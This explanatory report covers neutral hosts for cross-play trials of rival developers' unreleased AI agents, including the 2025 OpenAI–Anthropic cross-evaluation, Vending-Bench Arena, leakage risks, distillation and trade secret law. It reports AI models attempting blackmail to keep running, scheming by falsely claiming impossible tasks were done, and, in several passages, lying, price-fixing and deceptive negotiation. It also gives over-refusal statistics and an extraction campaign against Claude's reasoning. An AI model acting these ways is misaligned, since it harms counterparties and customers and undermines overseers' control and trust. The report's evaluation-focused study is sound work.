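# Neutral hosts and confidentiality for joint testing of rival developers' unreleased AI agents

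## What is a cross-play trial of unreleased agents, and why would rivals need a neutral host?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, tools and instructions that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Someone gives it a goal, such as ordering parts or repairing a program, and it works in a loop: it plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent, which excludes a model that answers one prompt and stops.

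The model inside an agent consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer adds a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control software that turn the model into an agent. (Reid and colleagues call the software that runs the loop a "harness" and the rest a "scaffold"; here "scaffold" covers both.) A different scaffold can change how well the same weights perform, so anyone who wants to know how a product will behave has to test the whole agent.

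Agents from different companies already work side by side. For example, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes Cursor, a coding tool in which agents running on several developers' models write code together. But testing has not kept up. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for building and testing their systems "in isolation". Eighteen months later, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) identified only two exceptions in system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's test results. One was a set of basic multi-agent tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses.

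A cross-play trial is a test in which agents from different developers interact with each other. In self-play, an agent interacts with copies of itself, so its developer can run the test alone. An agent is unreleased if its developer has not yet made it, or the model under it, available to the public. In a cross-play trial of unreleased agents, several companies would each bring the agent they plan to launch next, and someone would have those agents interact before any customer uses them.

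### The score table

Write S(i,j) for the result when agent i meets agent j on some task. With n agents the results fill a square table. The cells on the diagonal, S(1,1), S(2,2) and so on, hold the self-play scores, and all the other cells hold cross-play scores. The gap is the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of everything off it:

gap = (1/n) Σ S(i,i) − (1/(n(n−1))) Σ S(i,j), where the second sum runs over all i ≠ j.

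A large positive gap means that the agents do well with their own copies and badly with strangers.

S has to measure something that the users on both sides want, such as a correctly completed order, or the gap means little. In a contest, the off-diagonal scores depend heavily on the opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, playing the werewolves in a hidden-role party game, won 37% of its games against itself and 89% against other models. In some tasks, smooth cooperation is the failure. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), copies of Claude with a private channel had agreed on price floors by the third round, and they would have scored highly if S had counted agreement as success.

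If five developers each bring one agent, there are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairings between developers. If the task has two different roles, such as buyer and seller, each pairing has to be tested with the roles both ways, which makes 20 combinations. Adding the five self-play cases, where an agent is paired with itself, gives a table of 25 cells. A developer working alone with its own agent can fill only one of them.

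In an invented example, the agents place and accept orders, and the score is how many of 100 orders have the same total in the buyer's and seller's records.

| Buyer (row) / seller (column) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 92 | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| B | 90 | 94 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| D | 10 | 14 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| E | 92 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 93 |

The agents of developers A and B read and write prices without sales tax, those of C and D include it, and none of the four states which it does. E's agent includes tax when it sells and asks whether tax is included when it buys. When two agents treat tax differently, the few orders that still succeed are for untaxed goods. The diagonal cells, where each agent trades with a copy of itself, average 95, and the other 20 cells average 52, a gap of 43 points. Each developer, looking only at its own cell, would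 pass its agent.

The developers would need to see the individual cross-play cells and not just the gap, because half of the cells fail outright, the other half are fine, and no pairing scores anywhere near the average of 52. They would also need separate scores for each role. A and E score 14 when E sells and 92 when A sells, and their mean of 53 would not show that the trouble arises only when E sells. Hayler and colleagues average the two directions in their own cross-play score, which is reasonable for ranking models but less so for repairing them. Roles also affected scores in *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), which had pairs of models solve mazes by conversation, each seeing half the map. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did.

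Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so each cell in the table needs repeated runs. Davidson and colleagues ran each mixed pairing at least 50 times and each same-model pairing 100 times. At that rate, the five-developer table takes 1,500 runs for a single task.

### What separate testing misses

The cross-play table goes back to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), which was motivated by cases like self-driving cars from several firms meeting on the road. In the paper's simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent that trains with itself settles on one of the nine and gets 1.0 every time. Two agents that trained separately will match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. They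 would have got 0.9 every time if both had chosen the tenth lever.

They then moved to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and must pass hints. They trained twelve networks with each of four methods and paired the networks within each method. The methods' average scores ranged only from 23.93 to 24.09 points out of 25 in self-play, but from 2.52 to 22.07 in cross-play. Nobody could have told the worst method from the best using the self-play scores alone. The paired networks also came from one laboratory and one training recipe, so they were much more closely related than the products of two rival companies.

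Those agents had no language and could not ask each other what a hint meant. Language models can talk and have read much the same books, but models from different developers can still misread each other's signals. Hayler and colleagues tested them in a game where one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog behind a wall and can switch a light on or leave it off for the other player, Bob, who guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which leaves a safe net score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "light on" for the cat, which works perfectly with another Gemini. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean the dog and described this in its written reasoning as the natural convention. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

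That game is a hard case because it allows no conversation. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) let agents message each other freely in a long survival game for teams of three. They compared the scores of six mixed teams with those of the same models in teams of their own kind. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by 3.3 percentage points on average, though five did better on tasks that needed no coordination. The drop is large relative to the scores, which are low in this game. One team built around Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 11.9 to 5.0, and recovered only to 8.6 when the experimenters swapped the roles. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that six teams in one game is thin evidence.

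Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two agents can therefore fail together even when neither is faulty. Each followed its rules correctly, so a tester with only one of them would have found nothing wrong. The experimenters planted the clash, so the results don't measure how often such clashes arise by accident.

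Engineers usually handle this by testing the parts first and then only the interfaces between them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that this fails for agents because one agent's input is whatever another agent happens to write at that moment, so nobody can specify the interface in advance.

Other evidence suggests that cross-play isn't always harder than self-play. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker language model scored between what each model scored with its own copies, so there was roughly no gap between cross-play and self-play. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes cross-play going better than self-play, because two copies of one model tend to make the same move at the same moment and block each other, while a capable partner from a different model family breaks the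 tie. Self-play can also reveal problems by itself, since nearly all the models that Davidson and colleagues tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

So the gap may be large, absent or negative, depending on the task and on which agents meet. That weakens any claim that mixed groups are generally dangerous, but it is also the best argument for running the trial, since nobody can infer the gap from the diagonal. Because the result depends on which agents meet, a trial must also include complete products as rival developers would ship them. The language-model studies above tested only models in the researchers' own scaffolds.

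### Why test before release

Academics can already fill in a cross-play table for released models, because anyone with an account can query them. Hayler and colleagues accessed most of the models they tested through a single commercial service. A special arrangement is needed only before release, so the case for one depends on whether testing that early is worth the trouble.

The main reason is that faults are easier to fix before release. The developer can still change the prompt, the scaffold or the training before customers depend on how the agent behaves. Some fixes are small. Hayler and colleagues added a short text to the prompt telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions, and in the cat-and-dog game the agents switched to the safe option, though the same text made agents too cautious in other games. Other faults require changes to training. Anderson recounts that Claude lied, formed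 cartels and refused refunds in Vending Bench Arena, that Anthropic traced this to particular kinds of training, and that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left them out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8. After launch, a change like that requires a new model. If two released agents clash, customers will already have built around both conventions, and each developer can reasonably ask the other to change. Anthropic writes that people will learn what makes such interactions go well either "deliberately and early" or in production.

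However, finding shallow faults like the tax example before launch has only a modest benefit if the developer runs the agent on its own servers, because it can correct a prompt at any time. The benefit is greatest for faults in the weights, and for models whose weights the developer publishes, since nobody can recall published weights.

A developer has the most to lose from a trial in the weeks before launch, which is also when a trial would be most useful. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Before launch, almost everything about an agent can qualify, including what it can do, how its scaffold works and when it will be released. Launch reveals much of this, though not the weights.

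A developer could get part of the benefit alone by pairing its unreleased agent with its rivals' released agents. In the five-developer example, that covers four pairings, or eight if the roles are counted separately. But each rival's servers would receive every message the new agent sent to that rival's agent. The results would also apply to agents that the rivals may be about to replace, and pairings between unreleased agents would remain untested until launch.

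### Why a third party

For those pairings, neither company would hand its agent to the other, although that would be the simplest plan. A rival with the weights could run the model for as long as it liked, and no later inspection could prove that it had deleted every copy. A rival with access only to the agent's outputs could still attempt distillation, which means training its own model on those outputs to gain some of the same abilities. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what a party may reveal or do with information it receives, would forbid such misuse, but the injured company would have to show that an idea in its rival's next product came from the trial. Companies do sometimes give each other access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested one another's in 2025, though those models were already public.

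Whoever runs the trial also chooses the tasks, sets the scoring and reads the transcripts, including those of failed runs. No company would want a rival in that position, even if nothing leaked.

This is the reason for a neutral host, an organisation that runs a cross-play trial and competes with none of the developers taking part. The host would run the pairings, keep the full table of results and decide with the developers who sees which cells. It would also have to decide whether to tell each agent whose agent it is facing, which could affect how the agents behave. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixed groups split along the identity labels that the experimenters had given them, although every agent had the same goal. The host would also learn something about every participant, so the developers must trust it more than they trust each other.

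Three kinds of organisation could take on the work:

- an industry consortium, which the developers would fund and govern together;
- a government institute, meaning a public body whose staff test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute;
- an independent laboratory, a private company or non-profit that tests other firms' products.

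## What have rival AI developers already tested across company lines?

Rival developers have tested each other's models, and researchers have made agents from different developers trade and compete. Almost all of this work used models already on the market. The best-documented case is an exchange in the summer of 2025 between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

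OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI published its results on August 27, 2025, with a link to Anthropic's. OpenAI's account describes the models as "publicly released models", and GPT-5, which came out that August, was not among them. Fortune (2026) was therefore mistaken when it wrote that the two companies had evaluated each other's models before release.

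OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public application programming interface (API), which lets any customer's software send requests to a model. Anthropic also used an API, so neither company needed the other's weights. The only special concession was that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI does not specify which ones, but a typical example of such a safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model.

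OpenAI tested whether the models obey their operator's instructions over a user's, resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training), make up facts, and scheme. Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 when they had to guard a password hidden in their instructions. For jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for example by putting it in the past tense. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's staff reviewed many of the failures by hand and concluded that errors by the automatic grader caused most of the difference.

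The models differed most on factual questions. With web browsing off, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's hallucination tests, which measure how often a model makes things up. On one set of short factual questions, Sonnet 4 declined 81% of those about music and Opus 4 declined 62%, while each declined 33% of those about history. In a separate test about real people, the Claude models declined almost ten times as often as o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models in that test, but it also made up more. On the short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so they differed mainly in how often they guessed.

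In the scheming tests, the model acted as an agent under pressure. One scenario gave it an impossible programming task to see whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least and Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more, but overall the two companies' models barely differed.

Anthropic relied more on long, open-ended conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, an automated investigator audited each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. Anthropic also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model could do harm. Given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running. o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models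 to help simulated users with requests about drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

OpenAI found that Claude refuses more than o3, and Anthropic found the opposite. Both can be right, because OpenAI counted unanswered factual questions and Anthropic counted refusals in strange and extreme situations. But comparing the two "refusal rates" directly would be misleading, and nobody was responsible for making the companies measure the same thing.

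The companies shared results before publishing them, since OpenAI's post discusses what it learned from Anthropic's tests. OpenAI does not describe any rules for this sharing, such as a right to check the other's draft or to hold back a finding. Each company published findings that favoured the other. OpenAI reported that the Claude models did best at following an operator's instructions when a user pushed against them, and Anthropic reported that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4. This is some evidence that rivals can test each other honestly, at least when they publish together and both have something to lose.

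Both companies acknowledged that the comparison still wasn't fair. OpenAI had designed almost all its scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models. Its prompts for the operator-versus-user test came from people attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on the others. OpenAI's models also accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left it out. In one test, which required the model to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer, restoring that message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75.

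Anthropic also had trouble testing OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the transcripts, and its text-based scaffolds may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. It left out o3-pro, a variant of o3, because that model was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports", according to its report, quoted by VentureBeat. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, but concluded that more shared test software and standards would make another round easier. It said the American and British government institutes could help with this.

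Each company ran its own tests on the other's models, with no host between them, and their agents never worked on a task together. The exercise was therefore not cross-play and filled no off-diagonal cells of the score table. It came closest in Anthropic's tests, where Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models under test, but those agents were acting as examiners.

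### The dispute over access to Claude

At the end of July 2025, about four weeks before the joint results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes the Wired report that broke the story. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the access allowed for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

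Both accounts could be true. A developer that compares its unfinished model with a rival's learns where its own is behind, and would probably then try to catch up. The same queries can therefore serve as both a benchmark and product research. The contract had to distinguish between these uses, and Anthropic, which was both OpenAI's supplier and its competitor, decided that OpenAI had crossed from one into the other.

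The dispute shows that one developer can end another's access on its own authority, for a reason the other disputes. The joint exercise continued, so this isn't evidence that rivals are unable to test each other. In a cross-play trial, ending access this way would also hurt the other participants. If one of five developers withdrew, the table would lose that developer's row and column, or 9 of its 25 cells.

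A neutral host could reduce this risk by holding the accounts itself, under terms written for the trial. Those terms could state in advance what each developer may do with the results, which ordinary customer terms are not designed to do, but the host still couldn't force a developer to stay in the trial.

### Cross-company tests since then

On the day the results came out, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that AI labs should test each other's models for safety. Such testing doesn't seem to have become routine. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement, which suggests that they still had no standing one a year later.

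A company can test its rivals' released models by itself. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including its own. It looked for models that went along with harmful requests or did harm for motives of their own. The simulations covered more of the industry than the 2025 exercise did. But Anthropic wrote the scenarios and reported how its own models compared, so the other five developers may not find the results persuasive.

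Another arrangement is closer to a shared host for unreleased models. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all asked Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, to evaluate their models before release. Cognition runs them on Junior Dev, its private set of programming problems of the kind a junior developer might face, and tells each developer its model's score and specific weaknesses. Cognition isn't neutral, since it trains its own models and also builds Anthropic's into Devin. The developers presumably accept this because the feedback is useful enough to them. However, Junior Dev measures how well a model modifies existing code, not how well it works with another developer's agent.

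Google DeepMind has worked directly on the secrecy problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy. This work, too, involves benchmarking a model, not having rival agents interact.

### Experiments in which rivals' released agents met

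Academic researchers have filled in cross-play tables much like the one in the five-developer example. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five models haggled over product prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 product listings, for 15,000 negotiations in all, so a difference between two cells can't come from one pair getting easier products to trade. In 200 of the listings, no price would benefit both sides, so the right result was no deal. A host would want cases like these, because without them an agent that agrees to everything would look like a good partner.

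The five models came from only three developers, so 16 of the 25 pairings crossed company lines. All five models had the same prompt template and tools.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) shows more clearly how different companies' models deal with each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. The price determines how the two sides divide the surplus, which is the total gain a deal creates for them. The table shows the percentage of the surplus that went to the buyer.

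| Buyer (row) / seller (column) | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 54.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0 | – | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | about 61 | about 59 | – |

(The paper gives the sellers' shares for Qwen's sales, and the buyers' shares here are the remainder. The figures for Qwen as buyer follow from the published averages for the other two models as sellers, if both opponents count equally.)

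Qwen did well as a buyer but very badly as a seller, keeping only 21% of the surplus when it sold to Gemini. Its average across both roles was about 44%, which suggests only a mild weakness. Self-play would not have exposed the problem either, because the two sides' shares always add up to 100% when a model bargains with its own copy. Self-play shows how the surplus is split between buyer and seller, but not whether the model would lose to a different model.

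Whether these pairings count as failures depends on what S, the score in each cell, measures. The three pairs captured between 95.1% and 98.7% of the possible surplus, setting aside value lost to delay. A host that scored total value would therefore report that the agents work together well, but a company that used Qwen to sell its goods would disagree. Alibaba might also not want the 21% figure in a public report, a problem that a purely technical compatibility test would rarely raise.

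*Cattle Trade* (2026) adds opponents that belong to no developer. Seven models from four developers played 242 games of bluffing, bidding and bargaining. In 70 games all the players were language models, and in the other 172 a single model faced three simple programs that follow fixed rules. A host could use similar programs to score every agent on the same terms, including agents whose developers aren't ready to test them against a rival's. These scores wouldn't reveal clashes like the one over sales tax, which arise only between particular agents.

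Vending-Bench Arena, run by the San Francisco testing company Andon Labs, is the closest thing so far to a regular cross-play trial. Agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. On July 24, 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, the agents knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models they were, because each went by a human pseudonym. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

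In the solo version of the test, Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 over five runs, the best result of any model. It came second when it had rivals, although a difference of $400 in one round is too small to rank the top two. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives the $11,182 as the contest result, but it is the solo score.) The transcripts are more informative than the balances because they show that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. A solo run could not have shown this, since there would have been nobody to make the agreement with.

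An earlier round shows that a host would have to repeat the trial for each major release, because a good result for one version of an agent is weak evidence about the next. Anthropic had largely rid Opus 4.8 of lying and price-fixing, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, returned to deceptive negotiation. Its opponents in the Arena were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

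Some Arena runs may already have included an unreleased agent. Anderson found Arena results in system cards, which developers normally publish at launch, so those runs probably took place before release. TechFeed also dates the July round one day before Anthropic announced Opus 5, though the time difference between California and Japan could explain that. If an unreleased agent did take part, Andon Labs has hosted one developer's unreleased agent against its rivals' released ones. The rivals would not have had to agree to this or reveal anything new.

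### What nobody has yet run

A search on December 5, 2026 found no public record of a neutrally hosted trial in which unreleased agents from two or more developers interacted. Companies may have held one under an NDA. Government institutes and independent laboratories test unreleased models, but for one developer at a time.

Such a trial would produce results sooner than public research does. The haggling study, published in April 2026, included GPT-4.1 and o3, which Anthropic had tested the summer before. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, published in August 2026, included GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.6 Sol was already competing in the Arena by then. By the time public research reveals a clash between two models, at least one of the developers has often moved on to a newer model, and nobody knows whether the clash persists.

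A joint test would also include each developer's scaffold, which can contain rules that never appear in a laboratory prompt, such as a spending limit or an instruction to ask a human before accepting a price. Those rules could make a weak negotiator safe or cause a new conflict between agents.

Finally, both developers would be present when a fault was found, and could decide which of them should fix it. Andon Labs can show Anthropic that Claude colludes, but the Arena doesn't require OpenAI or Moonshot AI to examine what their own models did in the same conversation.

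## What could leak from a joint trial, and to whom?

When two developers learn from a joint trial how their agents clash, each also learns something about the other's product. Neither can fix a clash without some of this information. But a company deciding whether to take part will want to know what else could leak, who could get it and how much harm that would do.

### Assets and recipients

A developer has six things to protect. The first two are the weights and the scaffold, which together make up the agent. The scaffold usually includes instructions that users never see. The third is the agent's reasoning traces, the notes a model writes for itself before it answers. The other three are facts about the agent, namely how capable it is, when it will be released and which safety failures its developer hasn't fixed yet. The host also has to keep its test items secret, because a developer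 that knew them in advance could train its agent to pass.

Any of these could reach the rival developer, the host with its staff and contractors, the public, or thieves. The public might learn of them through the press or, if the host is a government body, through a public-records request. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume each developer runs its own agent and the agents exchange only messages. A leak is rated "unavoidable" if the trial can't take place without it.

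| Asset | Rival | Host, its staff and contractors | Public | Thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | serious | serious | serious | serious |
| Scaffold and hidden instructions | moderate, partly unavoidable | minor | moderate | moderate |
| Reasoning traces | serious | moderate | serious | serious |
| Capability level | moderate, unavoidable | minor, unavoidable | moderate | moderate |
| Release date | moderate, partly unavoidable | moderate, partly unavoidable | moderate | moderate |
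| Unfixed safety failures | serious, partly unavoidable | minor, unavoidable | serious | serious |
| Host's test items | serious, unavoidable once used | – | serious | serious |

Thieves get the same ratings as the rival because they could sell it what they steal. Losing the weights would be worst, but a trial like this doesn't require them to leave the developer's servers. A leak about what the agent can do matters less, since the launch will reveal that anyway and the rival gains only a head start.

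Even a leaked release date could do harm, because people bet on release dates in prediction markets. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential information on these markets. A financial data company flagged 77 positions as suspected insider trades, including bets on when GPT-5 would come out. A host's staff might know the launch plans of five developers at once. Competitors that share such plans with each other could also risk breaching competition law.

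Developers have to decide whether to let the host see their agents' reasoning traces. In the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2's written reasoning described the convention it had assumed, so the experimenters could see why it misread the light. Without the traces, a host would often know that two agents clash but not why.

The host can't keep a test item secret after using it either, because a developer that runs its own agent can log every message the agent receives. In the sales-tax example, the developer could train its agent to ask about tax in those 100 orders and no others. The host would therefore need new items for every round.

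### What a rival learns from ordinary play

A host can hide an agent's messages from outsiders, but the rival's agent has to read them for the trial to take place. If the rival runs its agent on its own servers, its engineers can read them too.

Suppose a buyer agent's hidden instructions tell it to accept any price up to a limit between $0 and $1,024, and the limit is the same in every run. A seller that asks for $512 learns from the answer which half of the range contains the limit. If it keeps halving the remaining range, after ten offers it knows the limit to within about a dollar without having seen the instructions. The host could prevent this by assigning a new limit for each run, but then the trial would no longer include the developer's own rule.

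Good ideas leak in the same way. In the five-developer example, E's agent asks whether a price includes tax. The other four developers would notice this after a few orders and could quickly add the same question to their own prompts. Customers would benefit, and E might not object to losing something so simple. E would object more if its agent's messages revealed a better way of planning long jobs.

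A rival also sees any failure that occurs in its own pairings. If the seller's agent talks A's agent into paying an invoice twice, the developer of the seller's agent will have the transcript. Anyone who obtained that transcript could try the same trick on A's customers after launch, so the table rates unfixed failures as serious.

Pseudonyms like those in Vending-Bench Arena do only a little to hide which developer built an agent. With five participants, each developer knows that an opposing agent came from one of the other four, and a habit such as asking about tax quickly narrows the list.

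### How much could a rival distil?

American developers say competitors already distil their models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). That month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made similar accusations against seven Chinese labs.

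The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory the same month. They allege that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that competed against Claude Opus 5 in Vending-Bench Arena. The accusations and the counts come from competitors and their government. Even so, a host that invited the leading Chinese developers would be asking Anthropic to join a trial with companies it believes are copying its models.

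A trial would expose much less text than these campaigns collected. Take the five-developer table again, with 50 runs for each mixed cell and 100 for each self-play cell. Suppose the host sets 20 tasks, and each agent sends 20 messages per run, each about 200 words long. B's agent meets A's in two cells, one for each way of assigning the roles, so B receives

2 cells × 50 runs × 20 tasks × 20 messages = 40,000 messages from A,

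or about 8 million words. A's four rivals together receive 160,000 messages. The host has those and another 80,000 from A's self-play, which makes 240,000.

In published research, "student" models, which are trained on another model's outputs, have learned from relatively few examples. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train a small model to follow instructions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with a stronger model and used only 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The s1 student outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

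| Source of the text | Examples, messages or exchanges |
|---|---|
| *s1* | 1,000 |
| A's messages to one rival in the trial | 40,000 |
| *Alpaca* | 52,000 |
| DeepSeek, as Anthropic reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| All of A's messages, held by the host | 240,000 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| MiniMax, as Anthropic reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
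| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | over 151 million |

So B would get about a quarter as much as DeepSeek allegedly took in the first campaign, and less than 0.03% of what Alibaba allegedly took. But the small volume is not much protection by itself, because it is still 40 times the number of examples in *s1*, and Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns harvested.

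The content matters more. The *s1* examples were hard questions with the reasoning written out, while most messages in a trial would be about orders and prices. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic has measured how much the reasoning helps a distiller. A student model trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 71.8% when trained on summarised traces. A student evidently learns less from summaries, but its score before training is needed to tell how much it still learns. In a trial, the rival needn't receive even a summary of the reasoning.

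Timing also limits the damage. Once an agent is on the market, a rival can get 40,000 messages from it by opening an account, so the trial gives away only a few weeks' lead, though a competitor might value even that. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. The risk is greater for a model that its developer doesn't plan to sell to the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, and a trial could be a rival's only lawful chance to collect such a model's output.

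A rival could also instruct its agent to try to extract secrets. One lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique, to see which would get it to reveal its reasoning, and a few worked. B's agent sends A 40,000 messages, enough for three experiments of that size. But B would be much easier to catch than a lab using fraudulent accounts, since the host would have the transcripts and know who wrote each message.

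Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. But some defences would spoil a trial. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. If A did this to B's agent, the host would be scoring a deliberately weakened version of A's product. The participants would have to agree beforehand which defences stay on.

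### What trade secret law protects

Copyright may not cover the text that the agents produce. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody can hold copyright in a model's outputs. Without copyright, developers would have to rely mostly on contracts and trade secret law.

The main federal trade secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects valuable information only if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and competitors can't readily discover it by proper means.

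Weights on a guarded server easily meet both conditions, and an unannounced capability can meet them until launch. The protective measures don't have to be perfect, but a company that lets outsiders see its secrets usually needs at least an NDA and some control over who has access. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. A developer that shows a host an unreleased agent can therefore keep the secret if the host has signed an NDA, but may lose it otherwise.

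A developer's NDA with the host doesn't bind its rivals, who also receive the messages. Five developers would need ten pairwise agreements or one that all five sign.

Information that a rival works out for itself is harder to protect, because the Act permits reverse engineering, independent derivation and any other lawful means of acquiring information. If B's engineers infer A's spending limit from prices that A's agent accepted in normal play, they have probably stolen nothing, unless they had promised not to make such inferences. Collecting information on a large scale can change this. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking enough of them could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them. A developer might argue the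 same about 40,000 harvested messages, although a model's abilities are harder to define than a database.

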